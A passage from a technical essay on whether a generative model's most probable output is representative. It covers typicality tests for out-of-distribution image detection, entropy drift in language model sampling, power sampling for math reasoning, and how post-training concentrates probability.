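Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, doubts that noise is the whole cause. Eikema cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which translation models gave the empty string a higher probability than the human translation, even though the training data contained no empty examples, which makes contamination with blanks an unlikely explanation. Eikema suggests that generalisation also plays a part. Training data usually contains only one continuation of any given context, so to handle new contexts a model has to pool evidence from contexts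 that seem similar but may call for different continuations. The model then gives some probability to unsuitable words, which adds up over a whole text. Eikema offers this as a hypothesis, without experiments. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the successor to *MAP's not dead yet*, extends the noise argument to chatbots trained on human feedback, but claims only that noise could produce the defects.

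### House numbers and the typicality test

Image researchers have had a similar dispute. One way to detect inputs unlike a system's training data is to train a generative model on that data and flag any image to which the model gives a low density, which these researchers call a low likelihood. The method fails badly on some pairs of datasets. Glow, an image generator whose densities are easy to compute, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to its own training images, even though its samples never looked like house numbers.

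In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed that images of house numbers lie in a region of high density but tiny volume, like the center of a Gaussian. As support, they cited a model trained on pictures of clothing. It gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested but never generated one.

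They therefore built a test that flags images for being too probable as well as too improbable. It works on batches of M images:

1. Train the model, holding back some images for validation.
2. Estimate the entropy as the average surprisal of the N training images, Ĥ = −(1/N) [log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_N)].
3. Draw many random batches of M validation images, and record how far each batch's average surprisal is from Ĥ.
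4. Set the threshold ε so that 99% of these distances fall below it.
5. For a new batch, compute the distance between its average surprisal and Ĥ, and flag the batch if the distance exceeds ε.

The table shows how often the test flagged unfamiliar images when Glow was the model. The test flagged at most 2% of batches of familiar images. ImageNet is a large and varied collection of photographs.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
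|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

These results are weaker evidence about single images. By the law of large numbers, the average surprisal of a large batch varies little even if individual images vary widely, so a modest difference between two groups becomes easy to see. The test also can't detect a difference that leaves surprisal unchanged. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the faces, and the test could not reliably distinguish them.

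### Estimation error as the rival explanation

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think that the model is wrong about house numbers. Their first proposition is that no test of single images can beat guessing against every possible kind of unfamiliar input. A test reduces an image to a number, such as its log density, and some other distribution will always produce the same numbers equally often. For example, if you draw points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and flip the sign of one coordinate wherever the two signs differ, every point ends up in the upper right or lower left quarter of the plane. Their densities under that Gaussian haven't changed, so no test based on density alone can detect that half the plane is empty. The proposition limits every test, including the typicality test, but it doesn't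 explain why the house numbers scored so highly.

Their second proposition concerns a distribution's support, which is roughly the set of outcomes it can produce. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs could produce house numbers, no test could separate the photographs from house numbers without error. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible and conclude that the supports do not overlap. But the proposition implies only that the error is above zero. That would be true even if the distribution produced a house number once in 10^100 draws, and the error would then be too small to notice. Their simpler argument is more persuasive. Nobody would expect a house number from a source of animal and vehicle photographs, however many images they drew, though Zhang and colleagues concede that this is untestable.

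They also show that, with overlapping supports, a wrong model can detect unfamiliar images better than a perfect one. The best detector ranks images by their density under the familiar distribution divided by their density under the unfamiliar one, and the true density alone generally gives a different ranking. They treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. Given one of the first model's images and one celebrity face, the second model ranked the first model's image higher 98% of the time, compared with 96% for the first model itself. Success at detecting unfamiliar images, including the typicality test's, is therefore poor evidence about whether a model's densities are right.

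They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set leaves out the all-heads sequence. Replacing one sequence in the set that has 75% heads with all heads gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable, so small size and high probability cannot justify calling all heads an outlier. The typical set is special only because its members are nearly equally probable, and detecting outliers doesn't require that. They are right about the set, but all heads still has an extreme number of heads.

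Zhang and colleagues show that a tiny model error would be enough to give the house numbers their high likelihood. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and 100 other images have a true probability of zero. A model that spreads 0.01% of its probability evenly over those 100 makes each of them more probable than any real image. The average surprisal of real images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats, and the model's samples are almost always good. The arithmetic is the same as in the blank-text example, except that the error comes from learning instead of bad data. In both cases, the good outcomes must far outnumber the bad ones.

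That may well be true of images, since there are far more ways to draw a texture than a smooth surface, and pictures of house numbers tend to be smooth. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports that likelihoods closely follow how much simple compression software shrinks an image, and that single-color images have the highest likelihoods. The typicality test also points to estimation error. Step 2 averages over training images because that worked markedly better than averaging over the model's own samples, but the two averages would agree if the model were perfect.

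### A position in between

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, found that the reversal does not require a deep network. They fitted an ordinary Gaussian to the photographs in CIFAR-10, and it gave the photograph a higher density than the house number in only 2% of pairs. The figure was 16% for PixelCNN++, a deep model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. But a Gaussian is a crude model of photographs, so we cannot infer from its failure what a perfect model would do.

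Another of their experiments tests this view more directly, because they knew the true distribution. They treated a trained image generator as the truth and made unusual images by setting half of its random inputs to zero, which moves the inputs toward their high-density center. These images tended to have higher densities than the generator's ordinary output, and those densities were correct because the generator defined the true distribution. But when the researchers trained two other models on 80,000 ordinary samples, one of them reproduced much less of the difference. Unusual images can therefore have a high density under a correct model, though a learned model can still get that density badly wrong.

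Wang and colleagues also proposed a test that depends less on accurate densities. It predicts each pixel from the ones before it and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. For familiar images, they should not be. Even with the simple Gaussian, this test ranked photographs and house numbers correctly 95% of the time. A model can evidently have enough information to recognize unfamiliar images even when it assigns them higher densities than familiar ones. The researchers add that the theorems guaranteeing that surprisal falls in a narrow band cover only special classes of distributions, which may not include the distribution of photographs.

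The dispute continues. *Resultant* (2024) calls the failure unresolved, while *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) agrees with Zhang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 and house numbers probably have no images in common. Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so we can't directly check how much of the likelihood a model assigns to an image of a house number is an error. Some researchers have moved away from pixel densities. In *Forte*, Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) estimate typicality from features learned by other networks, on the grounds that images with similar pixels can differ in content.

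### Why plain samples can also read badly

Errors in a model can also move its typical set away from real data. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) applied the typicality test to generative adversarial networks, image generators trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. For every generator studied, the training images fell outside the typical set of the generator's output.

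Language models have a similar problem. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2's surprisal was 4.6 bits per token on human text and 5.9 on its own long samples. In a perfect model the two would be equal. Three other models also had higher surprisal on their own text, and the gap widened as the text went on.

Small errors can cause a large drift because a model is trained on human text but generates each token from its own earlier output. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that writes like a person but has a small chance at every step of switching permanently to random tokens. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000, the text has 1,000 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000. On human text, this flaw raises the model's loss by just 0.0014 bits per token, which would hardly show in an ordinary evaluation. But 63% of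 the texts the model generates switch before the end, and on average 37% of all generated tokens are random. If human text has an entropy of 4.6 bits per token, the model's text has about 8.6.

In general, the guaranteed limit on the drift grows with the square root of the product of the error per token and the length of the text. Once that product reaches about 1, as it does in this example, the limit no longer rules out even the largest possible drift.

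A long sample from such a model still has about the surprisal that the model's entropy predicts, so it is typical of the model. It is not typical of human writing, which is too predictable to belong to the model's typical set. Moving part of the way toward the mode can therefore make text more like human writing, but text at the mode itself is more predictable than what people write. Low temperatures and nucleus sampling help by lowering the entropy.

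Increasing model size reduces the drift only slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured it in base models with up to 72 billion parameters, using samples of up to 1,024 tokens. In the newer model families, making a model ten times larger reduced the drift by about a quarter for encyclopedia articles and stories, and by more than half for computer code. In the older families, larger models showed almost no improvement on text.

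They suggest that a model derails when it generates something it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the item ranked r is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of generating a one-time item shrinks as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. For ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps. For code α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −1/3. The measured rates roughly match this formula, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

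Post-training can cause the opposite error. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered entropy, and that in the largest models it lowered it too far, so that samples were more predictable to the model than human text was. The effect's size varied by model family. Instruction tuning and low temperatures both made the models worse at predicting human text, which the researchers treat as a loss of diversity. They prove that a procedure could correct the entropy without worsening these predictions if it could accurately predict how uncertain each possible continuation would become, but their version is too slow to use.

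### Entropy-aligned decoding

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, developed a practical method called EPIC. It builds on a correction by Braverman and colleagues that looks one token ahead. At each step, EPIC adjusts the probability of each candidate token:

new probability ∝ p(token) × e^(−αH).

Here H is the model's expected entropy over the next few tokens if it chooses that candidate. Suppose two tokens are equally probable, but one leads to 8 nats of entropy and the other to 18. With α at 0.2, the largest value in the experiments, the first becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second, so it gets 88% of their combined probability.

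The method sets α to the value that best predicts a set of reference texts. Ahmed and Singh prove that, at this value, the average look-ahead entropy matches that of the reference texts, and the model predicts those texts at least as well as before. A single α can push the model in only one direction, although the paper describes the adjustment as steering away from both gibberish and repetition. A positive value penalizes uncertain continuations and, if anything, makes repetitive loops more likely.

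Computing H for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. EPIC instead adds random noise to the log probabilities, chosen so that the token with the highest total is an exact random sample. It then needs H only for tokens whose totals are close enough to the highest that the entropy term could change which token is selected. The researchers estimate that this takes about four evaluations of H per step.

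With a look-ahead of four tokens, EPIC kept entropy much closer to the target than the usual sampling methods. To test quality, the researchers had ChatGPT-5 compare each method's output with that of min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less probable than the top one. EPIC won 58% of the comparisons on stories and 56% on news summaries. The next best results were 54% for top-k sampling on stories and 52% for nucleus sampling on summaries. EPIC's stories were also more varied than those from every other method except a high-temperature setting, which produced gibberish.

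Locally typical sampling won only 43% of the time on stories, possibly because it follows the model's entropy at each step, even where that entropy has drifted. But the researchers ran it with τ at 0.95, whereas Meister and colleagues had found 0.2 best for stories.

The gains are modest, and because the comparisons leave out plain sampling, we can't tell from them how much of plain sampling's weakness comes from drift. On grade-school math problems, EPIC scored 85.4%, against 79.3% for greedy decoding and 75.6% for the best of the other sampling methods. All the reported scores fit a test of 82 problems, and if that was the size, EPIC solved five more problems than greedy decoding. Greedy decoding sent most of GPT-2's stories into loops, but on these problems, which each have a single correct answer, it beat every sampling method tested except EPIC.

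## Third view: the top output represents the model well when uncertainty is low

On the third view, the mode is a good output when there are few reasonable outputs. "What is 17 times 3?" has one good answer, while an English sentence has many good German translations and the opening of a story has far more good continuations. People who hold this view expect the mode to be strange in translation and storytelling, and ordinary when the task or the training leaves few likely outputs.

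Part of this view can be proved. Min-entropy cannot exceed entropy, so if a model's distribution over complete outputs has an entropy of H bits, the mode has a probability of at least 2^(−H). This lower bound is one half for 1 bit of entropy but only about 1 in 10^15 for 50 bits, which is too low to be useful. A long text can have high total entropy even when every token is easy to predict.

### Translation and grammar correction

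Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammatical error correction. They trained networks of the same design, with 121 million parameters, on both tasks. To measure how much choice each task leaves, they took sentences for which several people had written an output, counted the edits needed to turn one person's version into another's, and divided the average number of edits by the average length. Translation scored clearly higher than correction at every sentence length.

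| | Translation | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of wider beams on quality | Peaks at a width of 4, then falls sharply | Levels off after a width of 10 |
| How often beam search misses the mode | More than 20% of sentences, even at a width of 500 | Never at widths above 10 |
| Sentences where exact search finishes within 1,000 evaluations of the network | About 50% | Nearly 100% |

The most probable correction had an average probability of 40%. That makes grammar correction similar to 100 flips of the 99% coin, where all heads comes up 37% of the time. A blank text that makes up a millionth of the training data cannot outrank a correction with a probability of 40%, so such noise in the data does not change the mode.

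But the two tasks differ in more than the number of good outputs. A corrected sentence is mostly a copy of the original, which makes the right length and wording easier to predict. Comparing sentences within a task avoids this problem. The more the human versions of a sentence differed, the less probability the model gave to its 100 most probable outputs. The rank correlation was −0.53 for translation, and −0.23 and −0.51 on two sets of corrections. The trend also held among sentences of similar length. These correlations show that ambiguity spreads probability out, but they don't directly measure how good the mode is.

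### Sharpening the distribution over whole texts

A math problem has one right answer but many possible written solutions, so a model can be nearly certain of the answer and still have a wide choice of texts. Do the more probable solutions tend to be the correct ones? Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from what they call the power distribution:

q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α.

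Here p(y) is the model's probability for the complete text y, and the sum runs over all possible texts. Setting α = 1 gives plain sampling, and increasing α moves probability toward the mode. At α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. For 100 flips of the 90% coin, the chance of all heads rises from 1 in 38,000 at α = 1 to 29% at α = 2 and 98% at α = 4.

Low-temperature sampling differs from sampling the power distribution because it raises the next-token probabilities to a power and renormalizes them at each step. The two methods agree for coin flips, which are independent, but for text they can disagree about even the first token. In the earlier toy model, "Yes" has a probability of 60% and leads to five explanations, while "No" has 40% and usually ends the text. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling raises the chance of "Yes" to 69%, while the power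 distribution lowers it to about 36% if the four less likely explanations are equally probable. The power distribution favors "No" because the bare "No" is the most probable complete text. Low-temperature sampling chooses the first token using only the next-token probabilities, so it doesn't account for "Yes" splitting its probability among five explanations.

Nobody can compute the sum over all texts, so Karan and Du used an approximate procedure that needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities:

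1. Write the next 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)^α × r(old)] / [p(old)^α × r(new)]), where r is the chance that step 2 would have produced that version from the other one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1 for the next block.

With enough repetitions, this gives true samples from the power distribution. Karan and Du's runs generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives their results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The last row shows results for the same model after reinforcement learning on math problems.

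| Method | Competition math | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

More probable solutions were clearly better here, whereas GPT-2's more probable stories were worse. Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained in math. Power sampling's largest advantage over reinforcement learning was on a different model's programs, 73.2% against 13.4%, but that is weak evidence because the training had lowered that model's score from 21.3%. Karan and Du didn't expect the exact mode to be best. An α of 4 gave the highest math accuracy, and accuracy changed little for values above 2.

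Later work made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial texts in parallel and copies the more promising ones. It matched or beat the original procedure in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, and ran 7 to 40 times faster. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrated the rewriting on a few high-entropy points. According to them, the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at these points, because elsewhere the next token is almost certain.

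### Whether more probable solutions are really better

These procedures now seem to have worked partly because they failed to sample from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with realistic amounts of computation the procedures never converge to that distribution and behave more like a search that keeps whatever is most probable so far. When *Power-SMC*'s method ran with 64 partial texts, the effective number of partial texts fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. A much simpler method, which draws several low-temperature answers and keeps the one with the highest average log probability per token, often did about as well.

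Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, scored 78.4% on competition math after this training, compared with 75.4% for low temperature. The base version's outputs collapsed into texts so short that the researchers reported no score, which looks like the same problem as the empty translation. Choosing among the base model's answers by total probability, which favors short ones, scored 62.6%, while choosing by average log probability per token scored 67.2%.

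I would therefore read Karan and Du's results more narrowly than their paper does.

They show that among solutions of ordinary length, the more probable ones are more often right, but not that the base model's single most probable text is even a solution.

Sharpening can make a wrong answer the most common one even when it also makes correct solutions more common. Suppose three correct solutions have a probability of 10% each, one wrong solution has 20%, and the remaining 50% is scattered over a thousand wrong solutions with different answers. At α = 2, the correct solutions rise from 30% to 43% in total, but the leading wrong solution rises from 20% to 57%. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this pattern in practice in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. In seven of nine settings, taking the most common answer was less accurate with sharpened samples than with ordinary ones, by up to 18.5 points.

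They also showed that the same α changes the distribution over solutions much more for some problems than for others. For α close to 1, the KL divergence from the original distribution is approximately (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the surprisal. If a problem's solutions vary widely in surprisal, nearly all the probability can end up on a few texts, while the distribution for another problem hardly changes.

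*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling on the same models. The sampled answers used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling, so they were not drawn from the models' unmodified distributions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, the competition math test described above, and AIME, a harder contest with 30 problems a year.

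| Test | Base model | Greedy | Sampled | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
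| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, greedy and sampled answers were about equally accurate. On AIME, greedy decoding always did at least as well as sampling, but its largest lead was only two problems out of 30. These models are also much smaller than current frontier systems. Power sampling gave no consistent benefit on AIME, where solutions can run to thousands of tokens. It raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, so repetitive loops like GPT-2's still occur.

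The last column bears on a popular theory that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model. One experiment tested this by letting Qwen3-4B write the text but substituting the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, about 4% of the time. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Keeping the trained model's opening word but using the base model's top token at later disagreements raised accuracy to only 14.7%. Much of the improvement therefore came from tokens that the base model did not rank first, so greedy decoding from the base model would not have chosen them.

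### The branching factor before and after post-training

Post-training can also reduce uncertainty on tasks that leave plenty of choice. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens a model chooses between. If outputs of N tokens have a total entropy of H nats, the branching factor is

B = e^(H/N).

A tree with B branches at each of N steps has B^N endpoints. This formula sets B^N equal to e^H, the number of equally probable texts that would have the same entropy. A branching factor of 1 means that only one token is possible at each step, and 2 means that each token is as uncertain as a fair coin flip.

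The researchers drew 50 outputs per prompt. For long outputs, they replaced the entropy with the surprisal per token, which the equipartition result for language models justifies. At each step they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so their figures are probably lower than plain sampling would give.

Base models had branching factors two to five times as high as those of their post-trained versions. The gap was largest at the start of a response, where it could be as wide as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the post-trained one. In one series of models tested on story writing, the branching factor was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after training on example responses, and 2.17 after further training on human preferences. Entropy fell from 2.0 to 1.1 bits per token overall. Training on example responses accounted for most of the drop in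 that series, but in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, preference training had the larger effect.

The branching factor also tended to fall as a text went on, in both base and post-trained models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. So continuing from its own text narrows a model's range of likely continuations, and post-training narrows it further.

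A few words may be enough to start the narrowing. When the researchers let a small post-trained model supply single words wherever a large base model was unsure, mostly near the beginning, the base model's branching factor dropped quickly. They suggest that post-training steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contained. The AIME experiments by Zhang, Lu and colleagues partly support this. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the accuracy gain.

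If post-trained models have few options left, the choice of decoding method should matter less. On multiple-choice science questions, switching from a cautious setting to plain sampling lowered the accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B from 78.0% to 63.5%. The post-trained version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. But the accuracy of a smaller post-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, so post-training does not always have this effect. Talwar and colleagues saw a similar contrast on competition math, where a low temperature raised the score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by 24 points and that of the post-trained version by 2.

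### Low uncertainty per token in a long text

A branching factor of 1.2 means low uncertainty about each token, but over 100 tokens it corresponds to 1.2^100, or about 83 million, equally probable texts, and over 1,000 tokens to about 10^79. Low uncertainty per token therefore does not guarantee that any particular text is probable.

How representative the mode is depends on where the uncertainty lies. Suppose that every step offers two tokens, with probabilities of 95.5% and 4.5%. This gives a branching factor of 1.2, and the most probable 100-token text makes up about 1% of samples. Samples differ from it at four or five steps on average. The most probable text's surprisal is about two standard deviations below the average, which is low but not extremely unusual. At 1,000 tokens, the difference is nearly seven standard deviations.

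Now suppose that 95 of the 100 tokens are certain and each of the other five is a choice among 38 equally likely options. The branching factor is again about 1.2, but no text has a probability above 1 in 79 million. The mode's surprisal is still exactly typical, as with the fair coin, because all the possible texts are equally likely. More generally, the branching factor limits how far the mode's surprisal can be from typical, because the gap between entropy and min-entropy cannot exceed the entropy itself. That limit is 0.26 bits per token at a branching factor of 1.2 and 2 bits per token at a branching factor of 4.

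Whether this matters depends on whether the choices change the meaning. If those five choices are all between synonyms, 79 million texts have the same meaning, and any of them can summarize the model's answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu that sorted post-trained models' answers by meaning. For 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all the answers fell into a single group. For those questions, the most probable text should agree in substance with the samples, if it is a normal answer. For the remaining questions, one text cannot show that the model gives more than one answer.

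### Probability and reward in post-trained models

Training on human preferences usually tries to raise the score from a reward model while keeping the KL divergence from the base model small. The ideal solution to this problem is

p₊(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where p is the base model, r(y) is the reward, β sets how strongly the training penalizes divergence, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log p₊(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

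Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, applied the equipartition argument to this equation, with whole texts in place of single symbols. In a large collection of texts drawn from p₊, the average surprisal is almost certain to be close to the entropy H₊. It follows that

average log p(y) + average r(y)/β ≈ log Z − H₊.

The right-hand side is a constant, so if one such collection is more probable under the base model than another, it must have a lower average reward.

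Under plain sampling, the proof implies that this trade-off will be small, because the law of large numbers also fixes each of the two averages separately. Tan and colleagues therefore had to vary the sampling method to get a range of values. They generated 2,000 texts with each of 25 settings from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful, then resampled the texts to correct for the settings. The correlation between average log probability and average reward was −0.93 across collections, while the correlation across individual texts was +0.38. The signs differ because more probable texts tended to have higher rewards, but settings that produced less probable text overall had higher average rewards.

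These probabilities come from the base model, so the result doesn't mean that the post-trained model's most probable texts are bad. By the equation above, the post-trained mode maximizes the score log p(y) + r(y)/β. Samples score lower on average by H₊ minus the min-entropy. If post-training has left little entropy in the whole text, the mode and the samples must therefore have similar scores. If a lot of entropy remains, the mode may have an unusually high base probability, an unusually high reward (whether or not the text deserves it), or both.

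### Repeated answers and verbalized sampling

In 2025, Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, and all three told the same one. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. The top output then represents the model very well but is a poor guide to the range of jokes people tell. The third view concerns only how well the top output represents the model.

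Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace the problem to raters, who tend to prefer familiar text to equally good but less typical text. If raters add a bonus of γ × log p(y) for familiarity, then by the equation for p₊, the trained model's probabilities for equally good texts are proportional to p(y)^(1 + γ/β). This is the power distribution again, with α = 1 + γ/β, so α is 2 when γ equals β. Even a perfect reward model would reproduce this effect, because it would correctly predict what the raters prefer.

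The effect is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and dataset produce too much variety, and that further training on examples can correct either too much variety or too little.

Good answers can become harder to find when outputs lose variety. *PRISM* (2026) describes post-trained models whose samples repeat the same few approaches, so drawing more samples adds little. In the AIME experiments, 16 responses from the base model had 15.6 different openings on average, against 3.2 for the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems at least once. The mixture that took only some of its tokens from the trained model solved 67.5%, although it was slightly less accurate on a single attempt.

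Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses and the probability of each. If the user asks for one joke, the most probable response contains only one, but even the most probable list of five should contain several different jokes. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would produce each joke.

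They may not be needed either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers at once, on questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original verbalized prompt covered 77.6% of the possible answers and the simpler request covered 92.8%.

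## Whether probabilities concentrate in real images and text

Long runs of the 90% coin nearly all have about the same surprisal per flip because the flips are independent. The pixels in an image depend on one another, as do the words in a text. The subject of a photograph affects all of its pixels, and someone writing a poem will choose less predictable words throughout. If one early choice shifts the surprisal of everything after it, the average won't approach a common value as images get larger or texts get longer.

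The typical-set test works only if there is a narrow band of surprisals to compare the mode with. If real images vary widely in surprisal, the mode may just be at the low end of the range that ordinary images cover. It could still be unrepresentative, but one would have to look at the image to show this.

Researchers disagree about whether image probabilities concentrate. *Entropy-Based Dimension-Free Convergence and Loss-Adaptive Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) assumes that the surprisals of natural images cluster around a typical value, but Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, measured the spread and found it very large. The papers do not quite contradict each other, because the first concerns discrete distributions, such as images that another network has turned into codes, and the second concerns pixels.

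### How to learn densities that are comparable across images

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. It uses a network that learns the score, which is the slope of the log density at each noisy image. But if two groups of images have nothing between them, you can't tell from the slopes within each group which one has the higher density. Guth and colleagues demonstrated this with a mixture of two 1,000-dimensional Gaussians with the same center but different spreads. Nearly all draws fell near one of two shells, and a network that had learned only the slopes got the difference in density between the shells wrong.

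Their solution uses the noise itself. With enough noise the groups merge, so one can compare their heights by following a path up through the noise levels and back down. The network computes U(y, t), the estimated surprisal of a noisy image y when the noise has variance t. Training fits two slopes at once:

1. The slope with respect to the image should equal the average of (y − x)/t, where x is the clean image. Learning this amounts to learning to remove noise.
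2. The slope with respect to the noise variance should equal the average of d/(2t) − |y − x|²/(2t²), where d is the number of dimensions.

Together these determine U up to a single constant. At very high noise levels the images are almost exactly Gaussian, so the known entropy of a Gaussian gives the constant. In the two-shell example, this method recovered the correct densities.

Nobody knows the correct densities for photographs, so Guth and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the choice of training images. They split the ImageNet photographs into two halves, trained one network on images from each half, and compared the densities the networks assigned to the same images. The densities differed widely when each network had few training images, but nearly matched when each had 100,000. This rules out luck in the choice of training images as the main source of the results,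 but both networks could still share an error, and the researchers have no proof that their training method leads to the right densities.

### The spread across ImageNet

For the main measurement, Guth and colleagues trained a network on 64 × 64-pixel grayscale photographs and used it to compute the probability density of each of 50,000 test images. They report densities in decibels per dimension. A difference of 10 decibels per dimension is a factor of 10 for each of the 4,096 pixels, or 10^4,096 for the whole image. The test images' densities spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension, a ratio of about 10^14,000. If the pixels had been independent Gaussian numbers, the densities of 50,000 images would have spanned only about 0.4 decibels per dimension.

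This is a ratio of densities, although the researchers call it a probability ratio. There are only about 10^9,860 possible images of this size with 256 levels of gray, and the probabilities of two random draws almost never differ by a larger factor than that. This limits the spread in the probabilities of digital images to about 24 decibels per dimension. The other 10 or so decibels must come from variation in density within a single step of brightness, or from errors in the model. The researchers put typical differences between images at about 10 decibels per dimension, which is within the limit for digital images but still far more than independent pixels would produce. A wide spread also fits the observation that photographs with the same number of pixels compress to very different file sizes.

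The images with the highest densities showed small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, while those with the lowest were full of fine texture. Lowering an image's contrast raised its density, but changing its brightness had little effect. A plain gray image had a higher density than any of the paper's example photographs.

The log densities had a long tail on the high side and a short one on the low side. They closely fitted a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many independent random numbers. A sum of many independent parts would instead have produced a narrow bell curve. Guth and colleagues cannot explain the fit, but they point out a simple distribution that has the same property. It is the same in every direction from its center, and a draw's distance r from the center follows an exponential distribution. Since the volume of a thin shell grows as r^(d−1), the density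 at distance r is proportional to

e^(−r) / r^(d−1).

When there are many dimensions, the log density per dimension is therefore close to −log r plus a constant. The distance r is a single random number that affects the whole image, so adding pixels doesn't average out its variation. The standard deviation of the log density stays at about 5.6 decibels per dimension however many dimensions there are.

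### Why the densest image is still a poor sample

A set of 50,000 photographs can include some that are 10^14,000 times as dense as others, because the probability of a kind of image depends on its volume as well as its density. Both textured and plain images turn up in the test set, so neither kind can be extremely improbable. Textured images must therefore occupy a larger volume, by nearly the same factor as their density is lower. Any particular picture of gravel has a very low density, but there are vastly more possible pictures of gravel than of a small object against a white wall.

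Guth and colleagues also examined the volume around individual images. They added noise to an image, removed as much of it as possible, and divided the remaining squared error by the noise variance. The result is roughly the number of directions in which the image can change and still look plausible, because noise in those directions cannot be distinguished from real detail. At the same noise level, this number was close to the maximum of 4,096 for the images with the lowest probability density and much lower for those with the highest.

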